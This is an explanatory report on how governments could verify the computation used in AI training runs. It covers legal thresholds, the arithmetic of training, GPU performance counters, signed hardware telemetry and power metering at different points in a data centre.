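# What each layer of AI computing hardware can reveal about training runs

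## The quantities governments want to know and the layers of an AI cluster

Companies build large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, in one data centre or several, that work on the same calculation for weeks or months. Since 2023 several governments have written rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Their reasoning is that computation roughly tracks capability and is easier to observe than data or algorithms. These rules require someone to find out how much computation a model took, and at present only the developer can. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all of them rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

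In an AI cluster, chips count instructions, switches count bytes, meters count kilowatt-hours, and schedulers log which job held which chips. Engineers installed these instruments for debugging, cooling and billing. A verifier, an outside party that wants to check the developer's claims, has to work with their readings or install better instruments.

### Training and inference

A language model runs as a long chain of multiplications between tables of numbers. Some tables hold text, which software has split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converted into numbers. The others hold the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts. Training repeats one cycle, the training step, many thousands of times, each time with a new batch of text. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the weights, predict each next token, and compute the loss, a single number that measures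 the prediction error. In the backward pass, they work back along the chain to compute each weight's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer update then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, as the calculation for a single weight matrix shows. Suppose the matrix W has m rows and n columns, and its input is a table X with one row for each of B tokens and m columns. The forward pass computes Y = XW. Each of the B × n entries of Y is a sum of m products, so the multiplication takes about 2Bmn operations, counting each multiply and each add. The backward pass uses a table G, the same size as Y, which holds the gradient of the loss for each output. It computes two matrix products from G. The first is the gradient for the weights, XᵀG, which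 the optimizer uses to update W. The second is the gradient for the inputs, GWᵀ, which is used to compute the gradients for the preceding matrix. Each product takes about 2Bmn operations, so the backward pass takes about 4Bmn in total.

The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass in ordinary training, but this ratio can change. A developer who freezes most of the weights can skip most of the XᵀG products, which reduces the backward pass to about as much computation as the forward pass. The optimizer update adds little to the total because it takes perhaps ten operations per weight per step, while the two passes together take six per weight for every token in a batch that may hold millions of tokens.

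Inference, or serving, means running a finished model on new inputs. It needs only forward passes, so the chips compute no gradients and change no weights. Serving has two phases that load the hardware differently. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time and reread the weights from memory for each token. Decode speed therefore tends to be limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic capacity.

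Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model generates many answers, a grader scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the work in such a run is therefore decode, the same work that servers do when a chatbot responds to users.

### What the rules count

The rules depend on three quantities: run size, cluster membership (which chips worked together on a run) and workload type (whether a chip was training a model, serving one, or doing something unrelated to AI).

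The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares this count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The legal thresholds are set as totals, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* defines FLOPs as operations per second.

US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but Illinois, California and New York use the same figure. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to the order. 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (a data-centre model from 2022) would take a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of their peak rate.

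California's SB 53 was the first of the state statutes and has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers foundation models trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (*California SB 53*, in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so on a natural reading it includes the decode work inside a reinforcement learning run. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, is the first of these laws to require independent safety audits,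 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and mitigate risks and report incidents. Developers can rebut the presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for any of these thresholds. Developers can distil a small model from a large one with a fraction of the computation, and newer reasoning models use much of their computation to answer queries. The thresholds will also cover more models each year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 models above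 that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

No federal statute had replaced the executive order by early December 2026. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would adopt the 10^26 threshold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more serious proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to follow limits "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is the obvious input to limit, and a limit on it would need to be checked while a training run was still under way.

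The 2023 order set a separate threshold for clusters, which Ansari gives as a speed of more than 10^20 operations per second together with networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at that speed would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The state laws set no such threshold, but they still depend on cluster membership, because a run's total is the sum of the operations on all the chips that took part, and a verifier who misses half the chips will miss half the operations.

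Workload type matters legally because only the operations used to train a model count towards the threshold. If the same chips train a model in March and serve it in April, only March's operations count. The 2023 order also relied on workload type when it called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models, a scheme that *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) analyses. A cloud company can only report these customers if it can distinguish training from their other workloads.

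SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. In doing so, the department must consider how far those definitions are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

### From the die outward

The die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. On an AI chip, most of the useful work happens in units built for matrix multiplication, which are surrounded by more general arithmetic units. Stacks of fast memory beside the die hold the weights, the data being processed and, during training, the intermediate results that the backward pass will need. Counters on the die tally what these parts do. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power.

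One chip cannot hold a frontier model or train it in reasonable time, so training uses many chips, and the links between them are the next layer out. Short, very fast connections (Nvidia's are called NVLink) join the chips within a server or rack. Network cards and switches join the servers, at roughly a tenth of that speed per chip. In training, the chips commonly process different shares of each batch and must sum their gradients before any chip can update its weights. This exchange is called a collective operation, and in the simplest arrangement it happens at every training step.

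Power delivery runs alongside these layers. Electricity enters from the grid through a utility meter, passes through transformers and rack-level distribution units to each server's power supply, and ends at voltage regulators next to the die, which step the voltage down to around one volt. Operators can meter it at nearly every stage. Instruments closer to the die can detect faster changes and combine the readings of fewer chips.

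The scheduler is the software that takes requests for computing time, decides which chips each job gets, and starts and stops the jobs. In a commercial cloud, its logs feed the billing system, so the provider has a financial reason to keep them accurate.

| Layer | Parts | Raw observables |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Arithmetic units, memory, on-die sensors | Instruction and operation counts; share of time each unit is active; memory in use; memory reads and writes; clock speed; temperature; power draw |
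| Links between chips | Connections within a server or rack, network cards, switches | Bytes and packets per port; source and destination addresses; timing of traffic; transmission errors; which port connects to which |
| Power delivery | Voltage regulators, server supplies, rack distribution units, utility meter | Voltage and current; watts per chip, server or rack; kilowatt-hours for the building |
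| Scheduler | Job queue, allocation log, billing system | Account and job identifiers; number and type of chips allocated; start and stop times; chip-hours; labels that the user typed in |

### Measuring, inferring and declaring

None of the entries in the table is a legal quantity, though the operation counter comes close. To get from one to the other a verifier either finds a layer that counts the thing itself, which is direct measurement, or works it out from other readings plus assumptions, which is inference from readings. (The word is an unlucky clash with inference in the sense of serving a model.)

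A meter can directly measure the power used in training, but not the number of operations performed. According to a figure Ansari cites, BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Converting that into operations requires knowing what share of the power reached the chips, how much energy each operation used, and how busy the chips were. A 20 per cent error in the energy per operation causes an error of about the same size in the estimated number of operations.

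The same gap appears in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The brief counts the amount of computing resources and their split between training and inference among the things outsiders could verify today or soon. But it also says that tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors cannot verify anything internal to the computation. Both statements can be true only if the verifier infers the split from patterns in the readings.

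The remaining source of information is a declaration, in which the operator (whoever runs the chips) states what the chips were doing. Current law requires nothing beyond this. A declaration can include information that no meter records, such as the model's name or the data it learned from, but its value depends on whether anyone can check it.

### The tenant and the owner

How useful a reading is depends on who could have altered it. Two kinds of operator recur in this literature, and evidence that works well against one can be nearly useless against the other.

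A cloud tenant rents its chips and controls little besides its own software. The provider owns the switches, meters and scheduler, and can read them without the tenant's help. Heim and colleagues base their proposal on this arrangement. They think providers can probably tell what type of workload a customer is running and how much computation it has used, mostly from data they already hold. Learning more detailed facts, such as what data a customer trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data. A tenant can still make its activity harder to identify by writing software that behaves oddly on purpose, or by dividing a run among several providers, each of which has records only for its own part. A tenant that rents whole machines may also control the operating system and the chip's driver, which makes it somewhat more like the second kind of operator.

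An owner controls the building, the meters, the switches, the scheduler's logs and the software through which the chips report on themselves. Ansari rates existing performance counters as weak against an adversary with this control, because they are accessible through firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and were designed for debugging. Some leading AI firms run their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced research happens at the largest cloud companies or in close partnership with them. The provider who would do the checking may therefore be the developer itself or have a large stake in it. If a government backs the owner, the problem becomes one of arms control. Ansari proposes that hardware in that setting meet a standard borrowed from nuclear inspection: it should show evidence of tampering, even if it cannot prevent it.

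### Five views on where to look

Proposals for checking AI training differ mainly in the evidence they trust most. The main positions are these:

- Read the chip itself, through its counters or through new security features that make it sign statements about its own work.
- Meter the electricity, with instruments that the owner of the chips cannot adjust.
- Watch the traffic between chips, on the ground that a large run cannot avoid sending data across the links.
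- Use the records that schedulers and cloud companies already keep.
- Have the operator declare its work and then test the declaration, for example by re-running pieces of it.

Most authors hold more than one of these views. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) offer the most developed combination in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which considers states that are determined to hide violations and that use thousands of chips for months. They divide the problem into confirming that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. They propose six layers of verification. Here "layer" means a separate line of assurance that could in principle do both tasks on its own, not a level of the hardware.

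One of the six uses security features built into the chips. Another uses network taps, which copy the data passing between chips for confidential analysis. A third uses analog sensors, such as power meters, to estimate the total computation. This complements re-running declared work on trusted machines, because the declared work has to add up to the sensors' estimate. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Scheduler and cloud records are not among the six, which makes sense because a state that owns the data centre can falsify them.

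Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on people to offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. They think operators can probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until these have undergone substantial research and testing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for verification hardware that rival states could both trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

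## The case for reading the chip itself

All the arithmetic in a training run happens on the chips. A counter on the chip could add up the operations as they happen, whereas a verifier who starts from energy, network traffic or chip-hours has to infer the total. The chip is also the only place to count memory traffic, because most of it never leaves the package that holds the chip and its memory.

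*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. In this scheme, each chip has meters for clock cycles or other signs of arithmetic activity, and a security module that generates a pair of cryptographic keys. The verifier receives the public key before any measurement starts. The module keeps the private key and signs each reading with it. The verifier can then use the public key to check that a reading came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. The verifier learns how much work the chip did without access to the model, data or code. Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal in 2024.

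Reading the chip also has practical advantages. AI chips already contain many of the counters, and a handful of companies design and make the chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would affect almost no other computing.

### What today's counters record

Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that most AI developers use) offer readings at three levels of detail. The coarsest come from the Nvidia Management Library, or NVML, which ships with the chip's driver. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) sampled nine of these readings once a second, with no measurable slowdown, to build a classifier that separates training from other work. The nine are GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in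 use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data rate in each direction over PCIe, the connection between a GPU and its host server. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides all nine.

None of the nine is a count of arithmetic operations, and their accuracy is partly unknown. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of plus or minus 5 per cent for power readings on two chip generations from the early 2010s, but gives no figure for the total-energy counter on the A100, a data-centre chip from 2020.

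Data-centre operators can get finer readings from another Nvidia tool, the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). Its counters are easier to understand if you know how a GPU divides its work. A program sends the GPU a series of small routines called kernels, such as one that multiplies two matrices. The GPU spreads each kernel over its multiprocessors (an A100 has 108). Each multiprocessor contains general arithmetic units and tensor cores, which multiply matrices.

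| DCGM counter | What it measures | Why it falls short of an operation count |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time with at least one kernel running | A kernel that occupies one multiprocessor scores as high as one that occupies all of them |
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of time with at least one group of threads active, averaged over all multiprocessors | Includes threads that are waiting for memory |
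| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were active | Gives one figure for all number formats |
| 16-, 32- and 64-bit activity | The same share for the general arithmetic units | The 32-bit figure also includes integer work |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory | Measures traffic, not arithmetic |
| NVLink and PCIe traffic | Bytes per second sent and received | Has no record of which job the data belonged to |
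| Total energy | Millijoules since the driver last loaded | Starts again when someone reloads the driver |

The most detailed readings come from kernel-level profilers, which engineers use to find out why a piece of code is slow. *Optimas* (2026), a study of automatic code optimisation, used Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Compute, to collect more than 1,200 counters for a single program. The chip can track only a few of these counters at once, so the profiler runs each kernel repeatedly and collects a different group each time.

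That repetition is slow. Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Wave*, proposed using Nsight Compute to check the size of a model that a cloud company is serving. *Wave* reads 24 counters for each kernel, and Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. At the lower figure, a three-month training run would last more than three years. Tracing the path a program takes through its code can also be slow. In one benchmark, *WarpGuard* (2026) had an overhead of 9.3 times when it traced every block of GPU instructions and 1.3 times when it traced only whole functions.

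Spot checks would slow training less. If a verifier profiled one training step in every thousand, and each profiled step took 54 times as long as usual, the whole run would take only about 5 per cent longer. But the operator must not be able to predict which steps will be profiled or swap in different work for them, and an operator that controls the software could probably do both. The manufacturer also has no ready-made view of how its customers use their chips. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (McDougall, Davies and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at Nvidia Research, describes collecting detailed performance data from GPUs in the field as a significant challenge for chip makers.

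### From activity to operations

GPU utilisation, the reading that most people see first, can greatly overstate how hard a chip is working. If a kernel keeps only one of an A100's 108 multiprocessors busy, GPU utilisation is 100 per cent, although multiprocessor activity is below 1 per cent. A verifier who multiplied the utilisation by the chip's peak speed would overestimate the amount of arithmetic done at least a hundredfold.

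Tensor activity is a much better starting point, because nearly all of the arithmetic in training a large model is matrix multiplication. The estimate is

operations ≈ tensor activity × peak operations per second × seconds.

But the peak depends on the number format. An A100's tensor cores can perform 156 trillion operations a second in TF32 (a reduced-precision version of 32-bit numbers), 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If the tensor cores are active for 40 per cent of a ten-second interval, the reading is the same whether the chip has performed about 620 trillion operations in TF32, 1,250 trillion in 16-bit or 2,500 trillion in 8-bit. The number of operations also depends on clock speed, because Nvidia quotes these peaks at the chip's top speed and tensor activity is a share of cycles. A chip that has slowed down by a fifth to stay cool does a fifth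 less work at the same activity.

A dedicated compute meter could avoid these problems by counting the operations themselves, or by counting active tensor cycles separately for each number format and multiplying by the operations per cycle, which the chip's design fixes. Counting cycles is probably easier. An A100 with all its tensor cores active performs about 221,000 16-bit operations per cycle, so a 64-bit tally of operations on a busy chip would overflow within two days, while a tally of cycles would last for centuries. O'Gara and colleagues would also have the meter record total instructions, memory transfers and data sent off the chip. Either version would count hardware operations, meaning everything the chip executed, which can be more than the training algorithm required.

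The tally also has to survive a power cut. O'Gara and colleagues propose a monotonic counter, which only goes up and keeps its value when the chip is off. Flash memory can store the value but is slow and wears out with frequent writing, so they suggest saving it about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last save if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an operator could cut the power just before each save and erase almost an hour of work from the total.

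### A month of counters on Perlmutter

The best evidence on how these counters behave across a large machine comes from Perlmutter, a supercomputer with 7,168 A100s at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, by Cankur, Austin and colleagues, analyses its DCGM counters for March 2025. The system sampled them every ten seconds, and users could not change that rate. The cleaned data covered 75,703 jobs. So continuous monitoring of tensor and memory activity is already routine at this scale, at least where the owner wants it.

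Cankur and colleagues estimated arithmetic speed as described above, by multiplying the activity of each type of arithmetic unit by its peak speed. They estimated memory speed similarly, then divided arithmetic speed by memory speed to get operations per byte moved. A job with a low ratio is memory-bound, meaning its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. By this test, 81 per cent of the jobs were memory-bound. Multiplying such a job's chip-hours by the chip's peak speed would greatly overstate the arithmetic it did.

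GPU utilisation was a poor guide to arithmetic here too. Across all jobs, it correlated more closely with power draw (0.78), temperature (0.77) and multiprocessor activity (0.76) than with the activity of the 64-bit units (about 0.51), which Perlmutter's users relied on most. Energy use could also be misleading, since memory-bound jobs tended to use more energy than compute-bound jobs with the same number of chip-hours.

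Chip counters can correct another layer's records. Perlmutter's scheduler gives every job whole servers with four GPUs each, and the counters show that 12 per cent of the four-GPU jobs used only one of their four chips. The scheduler's log shows all four chips as busy for each of those jobs.

These percentages are a poor guide to AI clusters. Perlmutter serves scientists, and 44 per cent of the jobs used only 64-bit arithmetic, while just 6 per cent used only the tensor cores. A frontier training run would look quite different. The method carries over, but it would need changes before a verifier could use it against an uncooperative owner. Cankur and colleagues sensibly removed jobs shorter than three minutes, jobs with average utilisation below 1 per cent, and all staff jobs, which are often tests or maintenance. A verifier could not copy those exclusions, because an owner could hide a training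 run by submitting it from a staff account or splitting it into very short jobs.

### What one chip's counters leave out

The Perlmutter counter readings were recorded with a time, a server and a GPU number, but no job number. Cankur and colleagues had to match each reading against the start and end times in the scheduler's log to find out which job it belonged to. This limitation is general, because a chip's arithmetic units execute kernels the same way whichever run they belong to.

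In the run of 10^26 operations on 30,000 H100s, each chip performs about 3.3 × 10^21 operations. A perfect meter on one chip would show that figure, but it would show the same figure if the chip had spent three months on hundreds of small, unrelated jobs. To get the size of the run, a verifier needs readings from all 30,000 chips and a reason to believe that no other chips took part. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could report some of its chips and conceal others, and they leave open how to combine trusted reports from many chips into a trusted statement about one model.

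Counting operations does not reveal their purpose. Forward and backward passes both consist of matrix multiplications, so a meter would add them to the same total whether the chip was training a model or serving one. Patterns across several counters may still distinguish training from serving, but that inference can be wrong even when the counts are accurate.

A monitor with access to the chip's memory could learn more, because memory holds the weights and gradients themselves. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that direct access could help to check claims about a model's architecture or take snapshots for auditors. But the same access could expose a developer's most valuable secrets, and O'Gara and colleagues note that it also gives attackers more to target.

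### Three guarantees for trustworthy readings

The main objection to relying on the chip is that the owner's software reads the counters. A reading passes from the die through firmware and a driver to a management library, and then to the program that requested it. O'Gara and colleagues say that users can directly control and reset today's performance counters. An owner who wanted to hide half of a training run could modify the driver to halve every reading.

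People who favour reading the chip generally accept this, and their answer is to change the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier is useless if the readings are false, list three guarantees that chips would have to provide:

- **A tamper-resistant read path.** The monitor must get its values from a source that the owner's software cannot alter, such as protected firmware on the GPU. Otherwise the owner can return invented numbers.
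- **Signed telemetry.** The chip must sign its readings with a key rooted in hardware, so that nobody can substitute the readings of an innocent job on the way to the verifier. Each message must also include a fresh random number from the verifier. Without one, the owner could record a week of genuine, signed readings from a chatbot server and send them again while the chip trains a model.
- **Verified monitoring software.** The chip or server must prove that it is running the approved monitor, because an owner could replace it with a version that labels everything as inference.

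The first guarantee is the hardest to do without. A signature proves where a reading came from, but a false value that enters the security module still gets a valid signature.

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter that might meet this standard. The cheapest is to adapt the existing counters, which he thinks could work for domestic regulators whose cloud companies cooperate. A design by James Petrie would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the die. Each block holds an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. It would be hard to disable so many blocks, but each one is physically exposed.

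The third option, which Ansari prefers for international agreements, is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a small guarantee processor, ideally with an open-source design, that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that goes in or out. A secure enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the signing keys, and it can also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and Aarne, like Ansari, think that evidence of tampering is enough for verification, since inspectors would notice if an owner had opened thousands of enclosures. Disabling the chip matters when a developer makes a promise about future use and might otherwise break it openly.

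The more ambitious versions of flexHEG do not rely on the AI chip's own counters. In the design Petrie and Aarne call interlock, all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through the guarantee processor, which could then recompute a sample of the work to check that the chip did what its owner claimed. They suggest the processor should ideally be fast enough to check one of the 192 multiprocessors on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about half a per cent of the chip's arithmetic. Guarantee processors on different chips could also authenticate one another and apply a rule to a whole cluster, which would partly address the problem that one chip's total covers only its share of a run. This would use the links between chips, so the proposal would no longer be purely about reading the chip.

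### What chips on sale in 2026 provide

Today's data-centre chips provide parts of the second and third guarantees. Ansari, drawing on a report by the research organisation RAND, describes three such features in Nvidia's H100: a secret key fused into each chip at the factory, a secure boot process that accepts only firmware with a valid signature, and attestation reports that software on the host processor can check. These features let a chip prove its identity and the state of its firmware, but they do not provide a signed record of how much arithmetic it has done. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current GPUs offer only limited trusted telemetry and that a capable adversary can modify or virtualise the GPUs, so it looks for signs of activity in timing and memory behaviour instead.

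Verified software is the approach closest to being a product. Processors with a trusted execution environment, an area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, can sign a record of the program they loaded. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using this to document how a developer trained a model. The signature makes the record harder to falsify, but it doesn't stop the developer from running other software without a record. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia's version for GPUs worked within a single server, and that Nvidia did not claim it could resist sophisticated physical attacks. A year later, Ansari still considered cluster-wide protection unready for production.

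These security features can also conflict with counting. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, trusted execution environments disable debugging features such as traces and counters, because those features could leak the data inside. An owner who turns on the protection a verifier wants may therefore disable the readings the verifier also needs. Chip designers could presumably have a future chip keep the counters running and show them only to approved monitoring software.

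No product supplies the first guarantee, which is a path from the counter to the verifier that the owner cannot tamper with. Nor does any product supply a compute meter that the owner cannot reset. Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. It puts on-chip metering in the second-lowest category, "requires R&D", which is for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It puts cloud billing records and coarse power monitoring in the highest category, "currently deployable".

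The expected delay is long. Ansari quotes Aarne and colleagues as expecting leading chip firms to need 18 months to four years for development, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, which would mean 2030 to 2034 for a project that began now. Retrofitting could be faster. They suggest, among other options, replacing the network card, which already handles a chip's traffic with other servers and can read its memory directly. They also mention an existing flexHEG prototype, which has no access to the chip's operation counters and works from high-resolution power measurements.

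## The case for power meters the owner does not control

An owner who controls a chip's firmware can alter what its counters report, but the chip still uses electricity for every operation. A sensor clamped around a supply cable measures the current through its magnetic field and sends the reading to the verifier without going through the owner's chips or software. To change the reading, the owner has to change how much power the chips draw, which usually means changing the work they do.

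Another advantage, according to Baker and colleagues, is that a verifier could fit such sensors to chips already in use, whereas relying on security features inside the chip may mean replacing the chips. Someone still has to design suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures. The verifier would also need a way to predict, from a declared workload and a cluster's specification, how busy the chips should be and what power trace they should produce. The meters have to cover every power supply, since a meter on the grid connection would miss chips that run on a generator behind it.

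### From switching transistors to watts

A chip's logic consists of circuits that act like tiny capacitors, which take energy from the supply when they switch between 0 and 1. For CMOS, the technology behind nearly all digital chips, the standard power law is

P = αCV²f + P_stat

Here C is the total capacitance of the logic, α is the fraction of it that switches in a given clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the number of clock cycles per second. The first term is the power used for switching. The second, P_stat, is the power the chip draws whether or not anything switches, such as the power lost to current leaking through its transistors.

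*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses this law to connect power to arithmetic. If a chip completes N operations per clock cycle, it performs F = Nf operations per second, so f = F/N. Substituting this into the power law gives

P = α(C/N)V² × F + P_stat

The quantity α(C/N)V² is the energy used per operation, written r. Everything that does not depend on the operation rate goes into an overhead term, P₀, which includes leakage, idle draw and cooling. Since all of these can change from moment to moment, the full model is

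P(t) = r(t)F(t) + P₀(t)

In the same paper's measurements, an A100 used about 0.77 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each extra 16-bit operation on zeros, the case that needed the least energy. At 247 trillion operations per second, the highest 16-bit rate the chip reached in these tests, that comes to about 190 watts. The overhead, measured with no computation running, was another 63 to 96 watts.

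To estimate the number of operations, a verifier would subtract the overhead from the metered energy and divide by the average energy per operation, which depends on four things:

- **Number format.** Multiplying 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit numbers, and the chip completes fewer of these operations per cycle. Changing the format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5.
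- **Operand values.** Multiplying zeros leaves most circuits in the same state, while numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible make them switch constantly. This was worth a factor of 1.88.
- **Data location.** Reading from the memory beside the chip takes about a hundred times as much energy per access as reading from memory on the chip. But a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times, so the location made a difference of only 4 per cent. It should matter much more for work that is limited by memory speed, such as decode.
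- **Voltage.** Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so a swing of 10 per cent either way changes it by a factor of about 1.5. This figure is an estimate, because the test machine did not allow its users to fix the clock speed, which determines the voltage.

The clock speed itself cancels out of r. A chip with a faster clock performs more operations per second, but each operation uses the same energy unless the voltage also rises, which it usually does.

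Of the combinations tested, 8-bit zeros used the least energy, at 0.79 picojoules per operation, and 32-bit numbers with unfavourable values used the most, at 19.5. One joule could therefore power anywhere from about 50 billion to more than a trillion operations. Knowing that the work used 16-bit numbers narrows the range to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. That is still a factor of two, so energy alone sets only a loose limit on hidden computation. These figures come from the energy counter on a single A100, used as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the supply cable would have its own calibration error and would also include power conversion losses in its readings.

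Owners also change the energy per operation for ordinary reasons. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. In the paper's simulations, lowering each GPU's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts slowed training by only 5 per cent. The same training would therefore use about 12 per cent less GPU energy, and a verifier who estimated the work from energy use without knowing the setting would underestimate it by that much.

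### From the board to the electricity bill

The closer a meter is to the chip, the more detail it can record. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second in five-second recordings. Their traces show the phases of a training step: the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update. The update is the easiest to recognise because the power drops briefly. Memory speed probably limits this phase, leaving the arithmetic units with less to do.

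Most of the signal from AI work was below about 20,000 cycles per second, so a much slower probe would be enough. Keeping only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, barely affected the accuracy of the classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp trained to tell training from inference. However, their probe cannot measure total energy, because it responds only to changes faster than 34 cycles per second and so misses steady current. To measure both the phases and the energy, a verifier would need a second sensor or a different type of probe.

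Fast probes also raise a confidentiality problem. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical side channels to recover neural networks' architecture and weights. A developer might accept a slow meter outside the rack more readily than a fast one on every board.

Most existing rack meters are slow. In Meta's racks, a circuit in the power supply measures voltage and current and passes on a reading every 100 milliseconds. A processor averages these readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs an average every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues checked the power supplies against an oscilloscope and found that the supplies consistently read too high. Sensors on the distribution panels, each of which feeds several racks, were more accurate, so Meta uses them to correct the rack readings. All these instruments belong to the owner, and a verifier would have to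 install its own.

One second is an unfortunate averaging time, because large training runs repeat their cycle of computing and communicating about once a second. Averaging over a window of τ seconds multiplies the size of a swing with frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging power readings over half a second reduces a swing that repeats once a second to about 64 per cent of its size. Averaging over one second removes the swing, because every window contains exactly one full cycle. The averaging in Meta's rack readings would therefore remove most of the training cycle before anyone logged the data.

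A purpose-built meter could avoid this even when measuring a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, were enough to detect the cycle when the operator made no attempt to hide it. That result comes from simulated power traces and assumes the meter does not filter out fast signals before sampling. With such a filter, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

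The utility's own records are far coarser. Utilities compare planned with actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). A 15-minute total covers about 900 training cycles. It can show when a large job started or stopped, but it combines the chips' power use with that of everything else on the site, including cooling equipment that uses more power in summer.

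| Measurement point | What it covers | Sampling rate | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables to one GPU | One GPU | 10 million readings a second in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests | Forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update |
| Existing rack meter at Meta | 36 GPUs with their processors, switches and fans | One-second averages, logged every few seconds | Slow changes in load |
| Purpose-built facility meter | A building or a large part of one | At least 2 readings a second | The repeated training cycle |
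| Utility records | The whole site | One total every 5 to 15 minutes | Energy use; large jobs starting and stopping |
| Electricity bill | The whole site | Usually one total a month | Energy use |

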